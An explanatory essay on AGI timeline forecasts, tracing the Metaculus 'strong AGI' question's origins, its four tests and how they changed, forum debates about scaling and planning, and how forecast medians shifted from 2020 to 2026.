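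Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models and the chips that run them, thought ordinary computers could never reach AGI. Parts of a chip cannot be smaller than atoms, a given area can only shed so much heat, and signals between chips take time. He expected hardware to reach these limits within a couple of years, after perhaps a hundredfold improvement, and more efficient networks to add another factor of 10 to 100. He saw quantum computing as the only possible route to AGI, so his forecast peaked around 2035 to 2037 and gave almost no probability to the years between then and 2100.

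The user Veedrac answered the point about signals with a thought experiment. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in the time a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next, about 5 milliseconds, so a computer the size of the Moon could pass signals around as quickly as a brain does.

Dettmers' forecast depended heavily on his definition of AGI, which required it to make no "silly" mistakes. He said he would roughly agree with Perez if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average. By 2025 the largest training runs used about a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, which is within the total increase he allowed. But he had also wrongly predicted that models would not improve much further.

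### Would a larger model learn to plan?

Forecasters disagreed mainly about what a much better language model would still lack. Sammy Martin, who posted as SDM, used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of four abilities that AI still lacked: understanding language as people do, accumulating knowledge over time, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. A system needs the last two to plan far ahead.

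Martin expected larger GPT models to achieve the first by about 2025. But AI had taken about six decades to get that far, and he thought the other three would take about three more decades even at twice the speed. He therefore put a lot of his probability around 2050.

Kokotajlo objected that other trends pointed to a much earlier date. He argued that if models kept growing as they had, GPT-5 would appear in three years, be a thousand times bigger than GPT-3 and match people at almost all text-based tasks. Martin answered that this would transform the world but would not be AGI, because an excellent text generator still would not pursue goals. He thought AGI within five years would require scaling to keep working and planning to emerge from it, and he saw little reason to expect planning to emerge.

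Gwern described a similar division between AI companies. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to OpenAI, complex behaviour emerges once a simple network is large enough. Under the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers must invent each part of the mind separately and can then scale it up. Gwern leaned towards the strong version but called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part". Martin cited Gwern's essay to support his own view.

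Martin was right that predicting text would not be enough. To get models that could plan through long tasks, developers trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts succeed. But this did not take decades. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first model trained this way to reason at length, and coding agents followed within months. Gwern's essay had asked whether GPT-3 would lead to much larger models at the core of planning agents, trained on thousands of tasks such as coding. A note added in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." Kokotajlo was closer on the overall direction, though GPT-5 took five years instead of three.

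Another user proposed that the two men bet on AGI arriving before 2030. The probability was 39% on Kokotajlo's curve and 5% on Martin's. With stakes based on the average, 22%, Martin would pay $78 if AGI arrived before then, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not. Each man's expected gain would have been $17 by his own probability.

The problem for Kokotajlo was that if he won the bet, he would either be dead or have much less need for money, so he saw it as a 61% chance of losing $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing. Martin said he would take the bet anyway, since if he lost he would be "far too excited/terrified/dead to worry".

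## Why was a harder question written in August 2020, and what did it require?

Several people in the LessWrong thread had forecast something harder than passing the January question's four tests. In October 2020 someone objected to the tests directly on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (Linch, 2020) had argued there that readers trusted forecasters too much, and the user jacobpfau asked how reliable the Metaculus date for AGI was.

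Matthew van der Merwe answered on 8 October that the question's resolution criteria were quite different from what people usually mean by AGI. He linked to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A program that chats well, resolves pronouns, passes a school mathematics exam and plays one Atari game might be useless at most jobs. He added that it was unclear how many forecasters had read the detailed criteria. If many had not, the median combined predicted dates for two different events.

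jacobpfau replied that he suspected most Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's criteria differ from its intent. He also thought that *Montezuma's Revenge* was an important part of the definition, and that without it the question would be "far from AGI." The game is the only one of the four tests that requires a system to learn something unfamiliar by trying it.

Nobody in the exchange had figures on how many people read the criteria. Metaculus scores people by the criteria, which gives them a reason to read them, but a weak one on a question that might stay open until 2200. jacobpfau had himself complained that on some questions people were "piling in on the median," which they can do without reading anything. Another user, Pablo Stafforini, defended the habit as sensible for people who know less than the crowd. jacobpfau agreed that it usually helps the individual, but worried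 that it dilutes the informed forecasts and hides how much thought lies behind the median.

People who cited the forecast were sometimes careless too. In another forum discussion, someone treated the Metaculus date as comparable to Open Philanthropy's forecasts of "transformative AI," a much more demanding idea. When corrected, they admitted they had not read the definition carefully enough.

### Barnett's question and his own forecast

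In the October exchange, jacobpfau also mentioned that he was helping Matthew Barnett, later a researcher at Epoch AI, with a new question that was still open for feedback. This was probably the August question, number 5121, but Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) gives its opening date as 23 August 2020, more than six weeks before that exchange. Barnett may have posted a draft in August and opened it to forecasts later, or he may have been working on a different question in October. Either way, van der Merwe's comment came too late to have prompted the August question, though Barnett's supporters clearly shared the concern.

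Barnett expected AGI much later than most people on LessWrong. His median in the August thread was January 2079, more than thirty years after the combined median of 2047. He gave a 5% chance that AGI would arrive by September 2029, a 25% chance that it would arrive by January 2049, and a 39% chance that it would arrive after 2100 or never. He was forecasting the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, and he thought turning an expensive, impressive demonstration into real economic performance would take a lot of work. He also thought that essential tasks that are very hard to automate would hold back everything else.

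He later moved his median to around 2060, with the early 2040s as the most likely time, and cut the chance of a date after 2100 to about 25%. This was partly because he now thought spending on AI development could plausibly exceed 1% of GDP. He still expected delays from regulation, the difficulty of making AI reliable, and the very high bar of automating physical labour and management.

In the same update, Barnett wrote that he now had a definition of AGI he was happy with, and that meeting it would be about as hard as creating transformative AI, or slightly easier. If he meant the August question, this is a little surprising, because a single demonstration would resolve that question. His main reason for a late date was the long wait between demonstration and economic effect, which would begin only after the question had resolved. His dates of 2079 and 2060 are therefore not forecasts of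 the August question.

### The four tests

Metaculus' text as of March 2026 lists four tests, as the January question does. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a fuller and older version in its mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*.

| | January question | August question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver medal | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
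| Language and knowledge | 90% on pronoun problems such as WinoGrande | 90% average on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% of interview-level programming problems in APPS, on the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

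The August question requires only that "at least some humans" can complete its tests, not a typical college-educated person.

In the Turing test, judges must ask difficult questions designed to favour the human participants and expose the machine. A judge with two hours and these instructions would soon try the nonsense questions that had caught out GPT-3. GPT-3 could not pass the test in any case, because it includes images and audio. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed, and the criteria also allow a "sufficiently similar" demonstration. That gives the administrators a lot of discretion, because a carefully run two-hour test is expensive and looser versions will probably be reported first.

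The car is a 1:8 scale model of the 1979 Ferrari 312 T4 Formula One car, or an equivalent kit. The system is given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, and has to assemble the kit. This physical task replaced a video game, which fits Barnett's view that physical labour would be slow to automate. But the change also removed the feature jacobpfau had valued in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A robot following an assembly guide has to see well and handle small parts, but it does not have to work out the goal for itself or learn from thousands of failures.

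MMLU consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gathered from exams and textbooks, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine and law. GPT-3 scored 44%, where guessing gives 25%, so it was much further from the required 90% than it was on WinoGrande. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score about 90% if each answered questions in their own subject. Hardly anyone could reach that score alone across all 57 subjects, so this test is hard to reconcile with the promise that some humans can complete it.

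APPS, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, is a set of programming problems written in ordinary English. Under "strict accuracy", a solution counts only if it passes all of the problem's test cases. The August question also counts only a model's first answer. This matters because a model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would have a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7^10), but its first-attempt score would be 30%. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems.

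Unlike the January question, which limited the SAT papers in a system's training data, the August question does not restrict training data. MMLU and APPS are both public, so a model's training data may include many of the problems and their answers.

The question's other terms are close to those of the January question. A single system has to meet all the requirements, and the rules on who decides and which date counts are the same.

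### The wording has changed since 2020

Barnett cannot have posted all of these tests in August 2020. The MMLU paper came out in September 2020, two weeks after the opening date, and the APPS paper in May 2021. The criteria also describe the car kit as "circa-2021." If people were still giving feedback in October, MMLU could have been added before anyone forecast, but APPS could not. No copy of the original wording is known, so it is unclear whether APPS replaced another test or was an addition. Anyone who forecast in 2020 answered a question that differed from the present one in at least one of its four tests.

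Metaculus later made the MMLU test easier by removing the requirement to score at least 75% in every subject, which Manifold's version includes alongside the 90% average. The minimum was still in Metaculus's text after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, but it was gone by 15 March 2026, probably because some of the exam questions are faulty. When researchers checked a sample in 2024, they found errors in 57% of the virology questions, so a system could know virology perfectly and still score below 75%. Removing the minimum was sensible, but it also brought forward the likely date of an event that people had already forecast.

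### Is the harder question hard enough?

Barnett later came to think his question was out of date. *Barnettian AGI*, a post written after Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato appeared in 2022, collects definitions of AGI and copies the August tests almost word for word. A commenter, evidently Barnett, thanked the writer for the citation but recommended a newer Metaculus question with a "more thorough, and clearer definition."

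The newer question consists of a single Turing test lasting at least two hours, with no car, exam or programming test. The judges and the human participants are all experts on contemporary AI and its usual failures. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, for example, it passes if half the judges pick one of the humans as the most likely to be the machine. Barnett apparently decided that expert questioners with enough time could test general ability better than a fixed list of tasks could. An AI also can't defeat them by training on the answers. But the test doesn't measure whether a system can handle physical objects, which he had given as a reason for expecting AGI late.

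80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers advice organisation, argues that the August question is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that could do most remote work might fail. It is too lenient because none of the tests involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system that couldn't do most remote jobs might pass. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the question being too lenient. The market's author worried about a rigid model that met the criteria but could not develop truly new abilities.

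People usually defend the tests as samples of general ability, since a single system that can hold a two-hour conversation, write programs, answer law questions and build a model car can probably do many other things. This argument was more convincing in 2020 than it is now, because developers have since built models that do very well on exams and programming problems but are much less reliable on long, messy tasks. The Turing test and the model car still give the argument some support, because developers can't get a system to pass either by collecting more exam questions.

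### What the forecast was in 2020, and where it is now

The early medians are poorly documented. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 was 50 years away, or about 2070. But 80,000 Hours calls the same figure a mean in its chart caption, and on a question like this the two can be decades apart. For example, if seven in ten forecasters say 2045 and the other three say 2150, the median is 2045 and the mean is about 2076.

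Scott Alexander's figure for 2020, the late 2030s and early 2040s, also points to an earlier date. If he was averaging the January question, which then stood at about 2032, with the August question, the August median would have been between the early 2040s and the mid-2050s.

Whichever figure is right, it cannot be used to measure the effect of GPT-3, because the August question opened almost three months after the GPT-3 paper and has no forecasts from before the paper. If a chart of this question starts before August 2020, the early part must come from another source. That source is most likely the January question, whose median in early 2020 was 2050 according to The Decoder. Joining the two would make it look as if forecasters had changed their views when the definition had changed.

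The later figures are firmer.

| Date the median refers to | Median date | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, month not given | about 2070 (possibly a mean) | not given | 80,000 Hours |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | not given | Leong |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | 2033 | nearly 2,000 | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | about 1,800 | Metaculus |
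| Mid-2026 | 8 November 2030 | about 1,900 | Metaculus |

Between the first two rows, the forecast drifted later during 2021 and then dropped steeply, much like the forecast for the January question. In 2023, LessWrong users fitted a straight line to the whole history of forecasts and found that the forecast date would meet the actual date in October 2025. When they used only the forecasts since the start of 2022, they got 31 October 2023. Instead, the fall slowed, and during 2025 the median date moved later by two to three years.

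Other forecasters who used nearly the same definition gave very different answers. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term political questions, gave a 25% chance of such a system by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that knows more about AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates too early, but it notes that the superforecasters had already been wrong about the growth of computing power used in training.

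The middle half of the latest Metaculus forecast for the August question runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Its median is about November 2030, a little over three years after the January question's median of 3 September 2027. On a third question, Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counted from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before the August question's median. Medians from different questions do not strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the third one. Still, this order would make sense if many forecasters expect AI to do more impressive things well before it manages the car or the two-hour Turing test.

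AI has met the MMLU requirement. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, using a method that combined many answers to each question, and OpenAI's o1 passed 90% the following year without it. AI can probably meet the APPS requirement too, since an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest, which are much harder than interview problems. But developers seldom report APPS scores, and the automatic tests accept only one answer to some problems that have several correct ones, so even an excellent model could score below 90%. No general AI system is known to have assembled the car or passed the two-hour Turing test, and the question had not resolved when Metaculus gave the November 2030 median.
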